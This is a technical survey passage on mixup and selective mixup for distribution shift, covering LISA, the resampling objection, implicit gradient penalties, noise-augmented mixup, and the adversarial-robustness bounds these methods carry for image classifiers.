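Even NoisyMix misclassifies more than half of the renditions. An ordinary ResNet-50 is about 92% accurate on photographs of the same 200 classes. NoisyMix therefore closes only about a sixth of the accuracy gap between photographs and renditions, and mixup closes about 6%.

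### Choosing which examples to mix

Mixup pairs examples at random and ignores where they come from. Selective mixup pairs only examples that meet some condition. The best-known version is LISA, which Yao and colleagues designed for training sets that record the domain of each example. For each minibatch, the program picks one of two rules at random:

1. **Same label, different domains.** A waterbird on water goes with a waterbird on land.
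2. **Same domain, different labels.** A waterbird on water goes with a landbird on water.

It then finds a random partner for each example under that rule, blends the pair as in mixup, and trains on the blends. Yao and colleagues use cross-validation to tune the probability of choosing the first rule.

Colored MNIST, one of their datasets, shows why this might weaken a misleading cue. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high digits (5 to 9). In training, 80% of the low digits are green and 80% of the high digits are red, so a network can do fairly well using colour alone.

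Suppose each image consists of two numbers, one for shape and one for colour. Shape is −1 for a low digit and 1 for a high one. Colour is −1 for green and 1 for red. The label is also −1 or 1, and always matches the shape. With a mixing weight of 0.7, typical pairs give these blends:

| Pair | Shape | Colour | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green low and red low (same label) | −1 | −0.4 | −1 |
| Green low and green high (same colour) | −0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
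| Green low and red high (common in ordinary mixup) | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The same-label rule changes the colour but not the label, and the same-colour rule does the reverse. A network that relies on colour gets both kinds of blend wrong, while one that relies on shape gets them right.

Blending the green low digit with the red high digit doesn't help to separate colour from shape, because the blend's colour predicts its label as well as its shape does. In ordinary mixup, 64% of the pairs that combine a low and a high digit are of this kind. Over all random pairs, the correlation between colour and label stays at 0.6 after mixing, because mixing shrinks the covariance and the variances by the same factor. Under either LISA rule, the correlation is zero.

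### LISA's results

Yao and colleagues tested subgroup shifts on four two-class datasets: Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, with a misleading link between sex and hair colour. CivilComments contains toxic and non-toxic online comments that mention demographic groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

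| Training | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| DomainMix | 48.0 | 53.0 | 65.6 | 63.6 |
| IRM | 70.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 66.3 |
| Upweighting | 66.0 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | 68.6 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| LISA | 73.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

DomainMix, an earlier method, mixes examples across domains. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) adds a penalty intended to make a network rely on cues that work in every domain. Upweighting gives rare groups more weight in training, and GroupDRO continually shifts weight towards the groups with the highest loss.

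LISA has the highest worst-group accuracy on three of the four datasets, but leads the best competing method by only 1.5 to 2.6 points. On Waterbirds, it comes second to GroupDRO. DomainMix does worse than upweighting on all four datasets and worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds, so mixing across domains isn't enough by itself.

LISA also lowers average accuracy on three of the four datasets, because the network gives up a cue that is right most of the time. Average accuracy falls from 97.0% to 91.8% on Waterbirds, from 94.9% to 92.4% on CelebA and from 92.2% to 89.2% on CivilComments. On Colored MNIST, average accuracy rises from 27.8% to 74.0%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the ordinary network must have been relying on colours that are misleading in the test set.

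On the three image datasets, each rule helped by itself, and the same-domain rule did slightly better than the same-label rule. Yao and colleagues expected this, because the domain strongly predicts the label in these datasets. For CivilComments, which has eight domains instead of two, they used only the same-label rule.

They also tested domain shifts on five datasets, including Camelyon17, where a network trains on tissue images from some hospitals and must classify images from another. They report that LISA again did better than earlier methods. They used only the same-label rule, and on three of the datasets, including Camelyon17, the best version ignored the domains and mixed any two examples of the same class. This is probably because the hospital is only weakly related to the label, so there is no strong misleading cue to remove. Knowing the domains therefore seems to matter more for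 subgroup shifts than for new hospitals.

### The resampling objection

Choosing pairs by a rule also changes how often each kind of example appears in training. *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (2023) argues that this side effect explains much of the improvement.

Suppose 80% of a training set belongs to class A, 10% to B and 10% to C, and each example is paired with a random example from a different class. All of A's partners then come from B and C, and most partners of B and C come from A. Counting both members of every pair, A's share falls from 80% to 49%, while B and C rise to about 26% each. With only two classes, the shares would become equal. Practitioners have long balanced classes by resampling, which doesn't require blending examples.

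The same thing happens in the coloured-digit example. Under the same-label rule, every pair contains one green and one red digit, so half of the low digits in the pairs are green instead of 80%. Under the same-colour rule, every pair contains one low and one high digit, so colour again does not predict the label. Picking pairs by either rule would therefore remove the correlation between colour and label, even if the program trained on the images without blending them.

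Blending examples whose labels match and blending examples whose labels differ both make the data more balanced, which would explain why these apparently opposite rules both work. It is harder to see why the blending itself would help equally in both cases.

The 2023 analysis also found that performance improved most where selective mixup brought the training distribution closer to the test distribution. By the same reasoning, the method should fail where it moves the two distributions apart. For example, if 90% of patients are healthy both in training and in the clinic, pairing healthy patients with sick ones makes the training data less like the clinic's data.

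A correlation like this doesn't prove that resampling causes the gains, but Yao and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Upweighting, which balances the groups without mixing examples, achieves 90% of LISA's gain over ordinary training on Colored MNIST, 95% on Waterbirds, 86% on CelebA and 80% on CivilComments. The remaining 1.2 to 7.3 points may come from mixing, though upweighting doesn't produce exactly the same proportions as LISA's pairing rules.

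Yao and colleagues attribute LISA's gains to cancelling out misleading cues, not simply to the additional blended examples. The objection could still hold, since rebalancing also cancels misleading cues. They also prove that, for a linear model, LISA has a lower worst-group error than ordinary training and ordinary mixup. Neither of those methods rebalances the data, so the proof doesn't separate the effect of blending from that of balance.

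The domain-shift results are better evidence for blending. When mixup pairs examples within a class regardless of domain, randomly chosen partners come from each domain in proportion to its share of the class. The proportions stay the same, so resampling can't explain an improvement on Camelyon17. The resampling objection is therefore strongest for subgroup shifts, where plain rebalancing is worth trying before selective mixup.

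### How mixing changes which cues a model learns

Wang, He and Cui (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*. They use methods from the physics of phase transitions to study when a model starts to use a cue and how much weight it then gives that cue.

Their simplest model predicts a label $Y$ from one cue $X$ by multiplying the cue by a weight $\beta$. This weight is the product of two trained parameters, $w$ and $\theta$. With squared error and a weight decay of strength $\mu$, the model minimises

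$$L = L_0 - c\,\beta + \frac{q}{2}\beta^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}(w^2 + \theta^2), \qquad c = \mathbb{E}[XY], \quad q = \mathbb{E}[X^2]$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss without the cue. The data enter through two averages, or moments. The first, $c$, measures how strongly the cue goes with the label, and the second, $q$, measures how large the cue is. The minimum is at

$$|\beta| = \frac{\max(|c| - \mu,\, 0)}{q}$$

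Such a model ignores any cue with $|c| < \mu$. It cannot distinguish a reliable cue from a misleading one, since both enter only through $c$ and $q$.

When mixup blends examples from different environments (Wang and colleagues' term for the training domains), the formula stays the same, but $c$ and $q$ become averages over the blends. Other methods for learning reliable cues add a loss term that penalises cues whose behaviour varies between environments. Mixup has no such term, so whether it suppresses a misleading cue depends on how blending changes the moments $c$ and $q$, and thus on which examples are blended together.

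The next table applies the formula to the coloured digits, treating each cue separately. Weight decay is $\mu = 0.2$ and every mixing weight is equally likely.

| Training data | Weight on colour | Weight on shape |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Random pairs, blended (ordinary mixup) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Same-label pairs, blended | 0 | 0.8 |
| Same-colour pairs, blended | 0 | 0.4 |
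| Either kind of pair, not blended | 0 | 0.8 |

Ordinary mixup lowers the weights on the misleading cue, colour, and the reliable cue equally, by 0.1, as 50% more weight decay would. Both selective rules bring the weight on colour to zero, but so does training on the same pairs without blending them. In this model, rebalancing alone therefore accounts for the improvement, and blending same-colour pairs halves the weight on the reliable cue. The calculation leaves out interactions between cues in a deep network, so it can't rule out a benefit from blending there.

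Wang and colleagues also tested methods that do add a penalty. They trained networks to distinguish low handwritten digits from high ones, with a bright marker in the corner of some images. The marker's correlation with the label was about 0.7 in training and −0.7 in the test, and a quarter of all labels were wrong. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Ordinary training had a test AUC of 0.215, below the 0.5 of random guessing, because the network relied on the marker. A penalty on differences between the environments' average features raised the AUC to 0.734, about as high as the incorrect labels allow.

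In that experiment, all environments contained the same digit images, which made the marker easy to isolate. When the environments contained different digits, a penalty on differences in loss only raised the AUC from 0.217 to 0.545, so removing a misleading cue is difficult even for methods designed to do it.

### Fine-tuning foundation models

Many classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from a huge dataset. Mixing during fine-tuning can damage these features as well as improve them.

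In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on unlabeled images, to detect images that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. This task differs from staying accurate on a new style or in a new hospital, where the images still belong to classes the network was trained on and it should classify them correctly.

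In one study, ordinary mixup enlarged DINOv2's feature norms (the lengths of its feature vectors) and made it worse at detecting unfamiliar images. The researchers suggest that DINOv2 already separates many classes well, and that strongly blended images blur the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar ones.

Their own version of mixup mixes more lightly for classes that the network already recognises well, and adds a penalty that keeps the feature norms from growing. The table shows the false positive rate (lower is better), which is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar when it correctly accepts 95% of familiar ones.

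| Treatment of DINOv2 | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.3% |
| Fine-tuning without mixing | 28.3% |
| Class-dependent mixing, no norm penalty | 30.4% |
| Ordinary mixing weights, norm penalty | 25.0% |
| Class-dependent mixing, norm penalty | 23.9% |

The penalty matters much more than the choice of mixing weights. Removing the penalty raises the false positive rate by 6.6 points, while going back to ordinary mixing weights raises it by 1.1. Mixup therefore seems usable with DINOv2 as long as something controls the feature norms. The comparison doesn't include ordinary mixup without the penalty, so it is unclear how much harm ordinary mixup does.

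Fine-tuning can do harm even without mixing. It raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.7% to 86.0%, but made detection slightly worse on three of the four sets of unfamiliar images. Average detection improved only because detection of unfamiliar textures became much better.

Other methods use mixing to prepare a network for a particular change. Heidari and Guo (2025), in *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization*, assume that nobody has images from the new domain but that someone can describe it, for example as "night-time driving in snow". CLIP, a foundation model that represents images and text in the same feature space, turns the description into a vector. The method, STAR, moves the average of the training features to this vector, finds the directions in which the moved features vary most, and projects the original features onto these directions. After blending the result with the original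 features to get $\hat{z}$, it applies mixup between an original example and another example's adapted version:

$$z^{\text{mix}} = \lambda z_i + (1-\lambda)\hat{z}_j$$

The aim is for predictions to change smoothly between the training domain and the described one. Heidari and Guo report that STAR outperforms earlier methods in image classification and object detection. But STAR also trains the network to imitate CLIP's image features, so it is hard to tell from the overall gain how much mixing contributes.

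Selective mixup can also be used to fine-tune a pretrained model for a chosen performance measure. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (Rangwani, 2024) describes SelMix, a method that does this with little computation for datasets in which some classes are rare. It can target measures such as worst-case recall, the share of examples the model recognises in the class where it does worst. SelMix can also be used when the unlabelled training data has different class proportions from the labelled data.

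## Mixup as a hidden penalty on the network's gradients

The mixup loss is approximately the ordinary training loss plus extra terms, which mostly penalise a network whose output changes quickly when its input changes. These terms are not written into the training code, so they are a form of implicit regularisation. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) derived them in *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?* and argued that they protect a network against small adversarial changes. This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who proposed mixup in 2017. Lim and colleagues extended the derivation to NFM.

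### From blended labels to moved images

The derivation is easiest to follow with two classes. The label $y$ is 0 or 1, the network outputs a single logit $f(x)$, and $p = 1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$ is the predicted probability of class 1. The cross-entropy loss is then

$$\ell(f(x), y) = h(f(x)) - y f(x), \qquad h(u) = \log(1+e^u)$$

The first derivative of $h$ at $f(x)$ is $p$ and the second is $p(1-p)$.

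The label enters this loss only through a multiplication, so the loss on a blended label is the weighted average of the losses on the two original labels:

$$\ell(f(\tilde{x}), \tilde{y}) = \lambda\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}), y_i) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}), y_j)$$

Training on a blend labelled "70% cat, 30% dog" gives the same average loss as labelling that blend "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time.

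Blends that contain more cat receive the label "cat" more often. Among the blends that carry the first image's label, large values of $\lambda$ are therefore overrepresented, and the density of $\lambda$ gains an extra factor of $\lambda$. This turns Beta(α, α) into Beta(α+1, α). The same holds for the second image with the roles reversed, so one formula covers both:

$$L_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\alpha)}\,\mathbb{E}_r\; \ell\bigl(f(x_i + (1-\lambda)(r - x_i)),\, y_i\bigr)$$

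Here $r$ is a randomly chosen training image. The rewriting is exact up to this point. On average, mixup is equivalent to moving each image part of the way towards a random training image and keeping its original label.

### The three penalties

Write $a = 1-\lambda$ for the fraction of the way that an image moves. Zhang, Deng and colleagues expand the loss in powers of $a$ around $a = 0$, which is the unmixed image, and keep the terms up to $a^2$. Averaging over $a$ and $r$ gives

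$$L_{\text{mix}} \approx L_{\text{std}} + R_1 + R_2 + R_3$$

where $L_{\text{std}}$ is the ordinary loss and

$$R_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a]}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top(\bar{x} - x_i)$$

$$R_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top\bigl[C + (x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^\top\bigr]\nabla f(x_i)$$

$$R_3 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{2n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\mathbb{E}_r\bigl[(r-x_i)^\top\nabla^2 f(x_i)(r-x_i)\bigr]$$

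In these formulas, $\bar{x}$ is the average training image, $C$ is the covariance matrix of the training images, and $\nabla f$ and $\nabla^2 f$ are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of the logit with respect to the input.

$R_1$ measures how fast the loss rises as each image moves towards the average image. $R_2$ penalises the squared gradient, and the covariance gives the most weight to directions in which training images differ most. A network can therefore be very sensitive to a change that never occurs among the training images without increasing $R_2$.

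$R_3$ depends on curvature, which is how the gradient changes from point to point. Unlike $R_2$, it can be negative. For an image of class 1, the factor $p_i - y_i$ is negative, so a logit that curves upwards away from the image lowers the loss. $R_3$ therefore doesn't simply favour networks with little curvature.

The mixing strength $\alpha$ sets the size of all three terms. The average of $a$ is $\alpha/(2\alpha+1)$, which is 1/3 at $\alpha = 1$ and 1/7 at $\alpha = 0.2$. The average of $a^2$ is half of this for every $\alpha$. In this approximation, changing $\alpha$ therefore scales all three terms by the same factor.

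### Logistic regression

Logistic regression has the logit $f(x) = \theta^\top x$. Its gradient is $\theta$ everywhere and its curvature is zero, so $R_3$ vanishes. If the training images are centred, so that $\bar{x} = 0$, the other two terms become

$$R_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a]}{n}\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,\theta^\top x_i, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\bigl[\theta^\top C\theta + (\theta^\top x_i)^2\bigr]$$

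The quantity $\theta^\top C\theta$ is the variance of the logit over the training set. Ordinary weight decay penalises $\theta$ equally in every direction, while $R_2$ penalises only weights that make the logit vary between training examples.

A dataset of two points shows how well the approximation works. Let $x = 1$ have label 1 and $x = -1$ have label 0, with a single weight $\theta$ and $\alpha = 1$. The approximate mixup loss is

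$$\log(1+e^{-\theta}) + \frac{\theta(1-p)}{3} + \frac{\theta^2 p(1-p)}{6}$$

where $p$ is the model's confidence on either training point. The exact mixup loss is an integral that one can also work out.

| Weight θ | Confidence | Ordinary loss | Approximate mixup loss | Exact mixup loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.436 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.276 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.164 | 0.278 |
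| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.293 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.458 |

When the model is 73% confident, the approximation is within about 1% of the exact loss, but at 95% it includes only half of the penalty. The exact loss is lowest at a weight of about 3.5, where the model is 97% confident, and rises beyond that. The approximate loss keeps falling towards zero as the weight increases, so minimizing it would make the weight grow without limit, as ordinary training would.

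The approximation fails because it uses only the loss's local behavior at the training points. A very confident model has a nearly flat loss there, since both $y_i - p_i$ and $p_i(1-p_i)$ are close to zero. The large losses occur further along the line, where a blend has crossed into the other class and the model is confidently wrong about its label. The same happens on any dataset that a linear model can separate perfectly.

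Zhang, Deng and colleagues also derive a shorter formula for logistic regression and related linear models:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\Bigl[\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\Bigr]\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{\lambda^2}\right]\theta^\top C\theta$$

They use a limit on $\theta^\top C\theta$, scaled by the average of $p(1-p)$, to prove a bound on the gap between training and test loss. The bound grows with $\sqrt{\text{rank}(C)/n}$, where the rank of $C$ is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. A comparable bound for weight decay grows with $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Mixup should therefore help more than weight decay when high-dimensional data vary in only a few directions. They extend the result to manifold mixup in the hidden layer of a two-layer network, where the covariance of the hidden features replaces $C$.

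The shorter formula's coefficient, the average of $(1-\lambda)^2/\lambda^2$, is finite only if $\alpha$ is greater than 1. At the values of 0.2 to 1 common on ImageNet and CIFAR, very small values of $\lambda$ make it infinite. The derivation also divides each mixed input by its own $\lambda$ and assumes that a linear model can absorb the change of scale, but $\lambda$ varies between examples and the model can absorb only a change common to all of them. The idea that mixup penalises variation along the data still holds, because $\theta^\top C\theta$ also appears in $R_2$, but the shorter formula can't give the size of the penalty.

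### How small the steps are

A Taylor expansion is reliable when $a$ is small. An average step of a third or a seventh of the way to another image is not obviously small, and some steps are much larger than the average. At $\alpha = 0.2$, most images hardly move, but about 10% move more than halfway to the other image, and these account for exactly half of the average movement. At $\alpha = 1$, a quarter of the images move more than halfway, and they also account for half.

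Lowering the mixing strength therefore makes long steps rarer but not shorter. The average of $a^3$, which governs the first neglected term, is 60% of the average of $a^2$ at $\alpha = 1$ and 65% at $\alpha = 0.2$. Weak mixing shrinks the neglected terms along with the retained ones, so it brings mixup closer to ordinary training but doesn't make the second-order description of the penalty more accurate.

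The published checks are more favourable to the approximation. Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a two-layer network on the "two moons", points forming two interlocking crescents. They trained one copy of each model on the mixup loss and another on the approximation, drawing the starting weights in the same way. The two loss curves stayed close throughout training, on both training and test data. Lim and colleagues made the same comparison for NFM with a two-layer network on noisy concentric circles, and also found the approximation generally accurate.

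Both datasets have only two input dimensions. A straight line can't separate two interlocking crescents, so the logistic regression could not become confident about every point. The two-point example also shows close agreement when confidence is low. Neither check covers a deep network that fits all its training images with near certainty.

A network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero, is made of linear pieces joined at kinks. Its curvature is therefore zero almost everywhere, and $R_3$ vanishes. But moving a third of the way to another photograph can cross many kinks, and the gradient can change at each one. The expansion misses these changes, which affect the real mixup loss, because it uses only the linear piece that contains the training image.

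### Shrinkage and label smoothing

Carratino and colleagues published a similar expansion in 2020, in *On Mixup Regularization*. Zhang, Deng and colleagues write that the two groups worked independently and that Carratino and colleagues' penalties are much more complicated. Carratino and colleagues emphasise two further effects, shrinkage towards the mean and label smoothing, which come from grouping the same blends differently.

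Instead of keeping the original label and allowing any step, one can keep the blended label and name the two images so that the first always has the larger weight. At $\alpha = 1$, this larger weight averages 3/4. The average blend built around image $x_i$, and its average label, are then

$$\bar{x} + \tfrac{3}{4}(x_i - \bar{x}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar{y} + \tfrac{3}{4}(y_i - \bar{y})$$

where $\bar{y}$ contains the class frequencies. Every image shrinks a quarter of the way towards the average image, and its label becomes less certain by the same proportion. With ten equally common classes, the correct class gets 77.5% and each of the others 2.5%. Replacing a one-hot label with a softer one like this is known as label smoothing. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the larger weight averages 0.90 and both effects are much weaker.

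The actual blends scatter randomly around these averages, which produces the gradient and curvature penalties. Both accounts start from the same loss, but dropping terms affects them differently. In the two-point example, the shrunken inputs are ±0.75 and the label of the positive point is 0.875. Training on these without the scatter penalties gives a weight of 2.6, compared with 3.5 for the exact mixup loss. The expansion around the original images gives no finite weight. For confident networks, softened labels therefore describe mixup better than gradient penalties at the training points do.

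### Higher orders and the sign of the first term

In *MixupE*, Zou, Verma and colleagues (2022) extend the expansion to any order and show that mixup acts on derivatives of all orders along the lines between training examples. Calculating these terms explicitly would be very slow, since the number of terms with high derivatives grows as $K^2$ for an expansion to order $K$. They therefore keep ordinary mixup, which includes all orders automatically, and strengthen only the first-order term.

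That term has a flaw early in training. For centred data and a ReLU network without constant offsets, the contribution of each example to $R_1$ simplifies to $\mathbb{E}[a]$ times

$$\hat{q}(x_i) = (y_i - p_i)\,f(x_i)$$

$\hat{q}$ is positive for a correctly classified example, so training reduces it, but it is negative for a misclassified one. Suppose the label is 1 and the logit is −1. Then $\hat{q}$ is −0.73, and doubling the logit to −2 lowers it to −1.76, so making the prediction more wrong reduces this term. At $\alpha = 1$, the change lowers the term's contribution to the loss by 0.34 but raises the ordinary loss by 0.81. The term therefore weakens the correction in this example without reversing it.

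With several classes, the term is a sum over logits, and some of its parts can be negative while others are positive. Zou and colleagues found negative values early in mixup training for two residual networks on CIFAR-10. Their method, MixupE, adds the absolute value of $\hat{q}$ to the mixup loss, averaged over the unmixed examples, and rescales the sum to the size of the original loss. It needs one extra forward pass per minibatch. They report that MixupE improves on mixup by 0.8 percentage points on ImageNet. A Wide-ResNet-28-10 had a higher training loss and a lower test loss with MixupE than with mixup, as expected from a stronger penalty.

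Zou and colleagues strengthen only the first-order term because, they say, it dominates the others when $a$ is small. Whether it dominates depends on the network. In the two-point example, the first-order term is slightly larger than the second-order one at a weight of 2 (0.079 against 0.070) but smaller at a weight of 3 (0.047 against 0.068). The gain in accuracy shows that the added penalty is useful, but not that mixup works mainly through its first-order term. Hu and colleagues also add an explicit gradient penalty to mixup, to improve calibration.

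### What noise adds to the penalty

Lim and colleagues' first theorem describes the hidden penalty of NFM, which mixes features at a random layer and then adds noise to them. The theorem assumes that

- the loss has the form $h(f(x)) - y f(x)$, which includes cross-entropy;
- $h$ and the network are twice differentiable;
- the noise has mean zero and finite variance;
- the mixing step and both noise levels are small.

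To express the last assumption, they multiply $1-\lambda$, $\sigma_{\text{add}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{mult}}$ by a small number $\epsilon$. For mixing at layer $k$, the loss is then

$$L^{(k)}_{\text{NFM}} = L_{\text{std}} + \epsilon R_1^{(k)} + \epsilon^2\bigl(\tilde{R}_2^{(k)} + \tilde{R}_3^{(k)}\bigr) + \epsilon^2\varphi(\epsilon)$$

where $\varphi(\epsilon)$ goes to zero as $\epsilon$ does. The complete NFM loss is the average over all eligible layers. $R_1^{(k)}$ is the first-order penalty of manifold mixup, which has the same form as $R_1$ but uses the features at layer $k$ in place of pixels. The noise adds nothing at this order, because positive and negative noise cancel on average.

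At second order, $\tilde{R}_2^{(k)}$ contains manifold mixup's squared-gradient penalty and two new ones. If the noise entries are independent and have a variance of 1, the new penalties in the two-class case are

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{add}}^2}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\|\nabla_k f\|^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sigma_{\text{mult}}^2}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\sum_j \Bigl(g_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial g_j}\Bigr)^2$$

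Here $g_j$ is the $j$-th feature of example $i$ at layer $k$, and $\nabla_k f$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to those features. $\tilde{R}_3^{(k)}$ adds the corresponding curvature terms, which can again be negative.

Additive noise penalises the gradient equally in every direction, and multiplicative noise penalises it most for large features. Mixing penalises it only in directions where the training features vary. This difference is consistent with NFM's large lead over manifold mixup on images with white noise, which also changes an image in every direction.

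The theorem explains less well why noise and mixing reinforced each other in the NoisyMix ablation. At second order, the penalties from noise and mixing are added, and no term combines them. The neglected higher-order terms do combine them, since multiplicative noise also acts on the mixing step. Two independent penalties can also have a joint effect on accuracy larger than the sum of their separate effects.

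### A bound on the adversarial loss

The link to adversarial robustness comes from comparing $R_1$ and $R_2$ with the damage an attacker can do. Suppose an attacker may change an input by any vector $\delta$ of length at most $\eta$. Against logistic regression, the best attack moves the input straight towards the decision boundary (the line or surface where the prediction changes). To second order, the loss becomes

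$$\ell + \eta\,|p-y|\,\|\theta\| + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|\theta\|^2$$

If the model classifies every training example correctly, $R_1$ contains $|p_i-y_i|\,|\theta^\top x_i|$ for each example. This equals the attacker's first-order gain for an attack of length

$$\eta_i = \mathbb{E}[a]\,\frac{|\theta^\top x_i|}{\|\theta\|}$$

$R_2$ is at least as large as the second-order gain at the same length, so the approximate mixup loss is an upper bound on the second-order approximation of the loss under attack. Lowering the mixup loss therefore also lowers an upper bound on the adversarial loss. Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove the same for ReLU networks, with the gradient at each example in place of $\theta$.

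The fraction $|\theta^\top x_i|/\|\theta\|$ is the distance from the example to the decision boundary. The bound therefore covers attacks that move the example up to a third of the way to the boundary at $\alpha = 1$, and up to a seventh at $\alpha = 0.2$. No such attack can change a linear model's prediction. The bound limits how much confidence the model loses under these attacks, but it doesn't cover attacks strong enough to cause an error.

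Zhang, Deng and colleagues also state a single radius that holds for all examples. It depends on the smallest cosine between an input and the gradient at that input. They measured the smallest cosine on 100 random points in ten dimensions, using a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. It rose from 0.00002 before training to 0.061 afterwards, and the cosines at several points exceeded 0.8. At $\alpha = 1$, a cosine of 0.061 gives a radius of about 2% of the length of the shortest input.

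Lim and colleagues' second theorem extends the bound to NFM. It uses two-class cross-entropy and assumes that

- the network classifies every training example correctly before mixing;
- the first and second derivatives exist at every training example and eligible layer;
- from each eligible layer onwards, the logit equals its gradient times the features, and its second derivative is zero;
- the gradient with respect to the input is not zero at any training example;
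- the features at each eligible layer average to zero over the training set;
- the features of every example at layer $k$ have a length of at least $c^{(k)}\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of features and $c^{(k)}$ is a positive constant;
- the mixing step and noise levels are small, as in the first theorem.

Under these conditions,

$$L_{\text{NFM}} \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon_i}\ell(f(x_i+\delta_i), y_i) + L_{\text{reg}} + \epsilon^2\phi(\epsilon)$$

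where $\phi(\epsilon)$ goes to zero with $\epsilon$, and the attack radius for each example is

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]\;\mathbb{E}_k\!\left[r_i^{(k)} c^{(k)}\sqrt{d_k}\,\frac{\|\nabla_k f\|}{\|\nabla f\|}\right]$$

Here $r_i^{(k)}$ is the absolute value of the cosine between the features and the gradient at layer $k$. The term $L_{\text{reg}}$ contains penalties from mixing and from both kinds of noise.

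Some of the assumptions are demanding. The third holds for ReLU networks and max-pooling if the layers have no constant offsets, but many real networks have them. Features taken directly after a ReLU are never negative, so they can't meet the zero-average assumption unless they are all zero. Lim and colleagues say that one can drop this assumption, but $L_{\text{reg}}$ then becomes more complicated. The first assumption fails early in training, when Zou and colleagues found negative first-order terms.

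In the theorem, noise adds a further penalty on top of the adversarial loss. The noise levels don't appear in the attack radius, so the theorem doesn't show that noise protects against larger attacks. Mixing hidden features doesn't extend the bound to larger attacks either. Under the theorem's assumptions, the radius is at most the average mixing step times $|f(x_i)|/\|\nabla f(x_i)\|$, where this ratio is the distance to the decision boundary if the network stays linear.

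### Margins and noisy predictions

Lim and colleagues give two further arguments for NFM's robustness. One concerns the classification margin, the distance an input can move in any direction before the prediction changes. They show that the margin is at least a constant times the gap between the top two logits, divided by the largest gradients of the two parts of the network. NFM penalises gradients, which should raise this lower bound, but only if the gap shrinks proportionally less than the gradients do. Halving all the logits, for example, halves both the gap and the gradient and leaves the margin unchanged.

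The other argument treats the prediction of a network with noisy features as random. If the noise is large compared with the change an attack makes to the features, the distribution of predictions can't change much. With additive noise only, the possible change is roughly proportional to the size of the attack divided by $\sigma_{\text{add}}$. This result applies to networks that also add noise when making predictions. NFM adds noise only during training, so the result supports noise injection in general more than it explains the NFM networks in the experiments.

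### Tests against real attacks

In tests with real attacks, the results differ sharply between weak and strong ones. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that changes every pixel by the same amount, in the direction that raises the loss. Zhang, Deng and colleagues used it to attack two wide residual networks on 1,000 images of house numbers. The network trained with mixup was clearly more accurate than the one trained without it. They drew the mixing weight from Beta(5, 0.5), which gives an average mixing step of 0.14, about the same as $\alpha = 0.2$.

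Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Lim and colleagues attacked residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with seven-step PGD. NFM substantially increased resistance to the attack on both datasets, but mixup and manifold mixup did not.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues say that their bound concerns small attacks, which tend to be single-step. But an attack's size is separate from its number of steps, and the bound covers every change within the radius, including any that a seven-step search finds there. If the bound explained the resistance to FGSM at the strengths tested, PGD of the same strength should fail as well. It is more likely that the tests used attacks beyond the guaranteed radius, and that mixup makes a single gradient step a poor guide to the most damaging change.

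NFM's results don't match the theory closely either. In the theorem, mixing determines the attack radius, but mixing alone gave little protection against PGD. Most of the protection came from adding noise, which doesn't enlarge the radius. Noise penalizes gradients in all directions, which could explain this, so Lim and colleagues' first theorem fits the results better than their second.

Adversarial training remains more effective against attacks. Lim and colleagues compared NFM with networks trained on mild PGD examples. The network adversarially trained at a perturbation level of 0.01 resisted PGD best, but its clean accuracy was about 0.5 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. The NFM networks were less resistant but 1 to 1.5 points more accurate on clean images. NFM with high noise levels did better than adversarial training against salt-and-pepper noise, which neither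 kind of training had included.

### From attacks to corruptions

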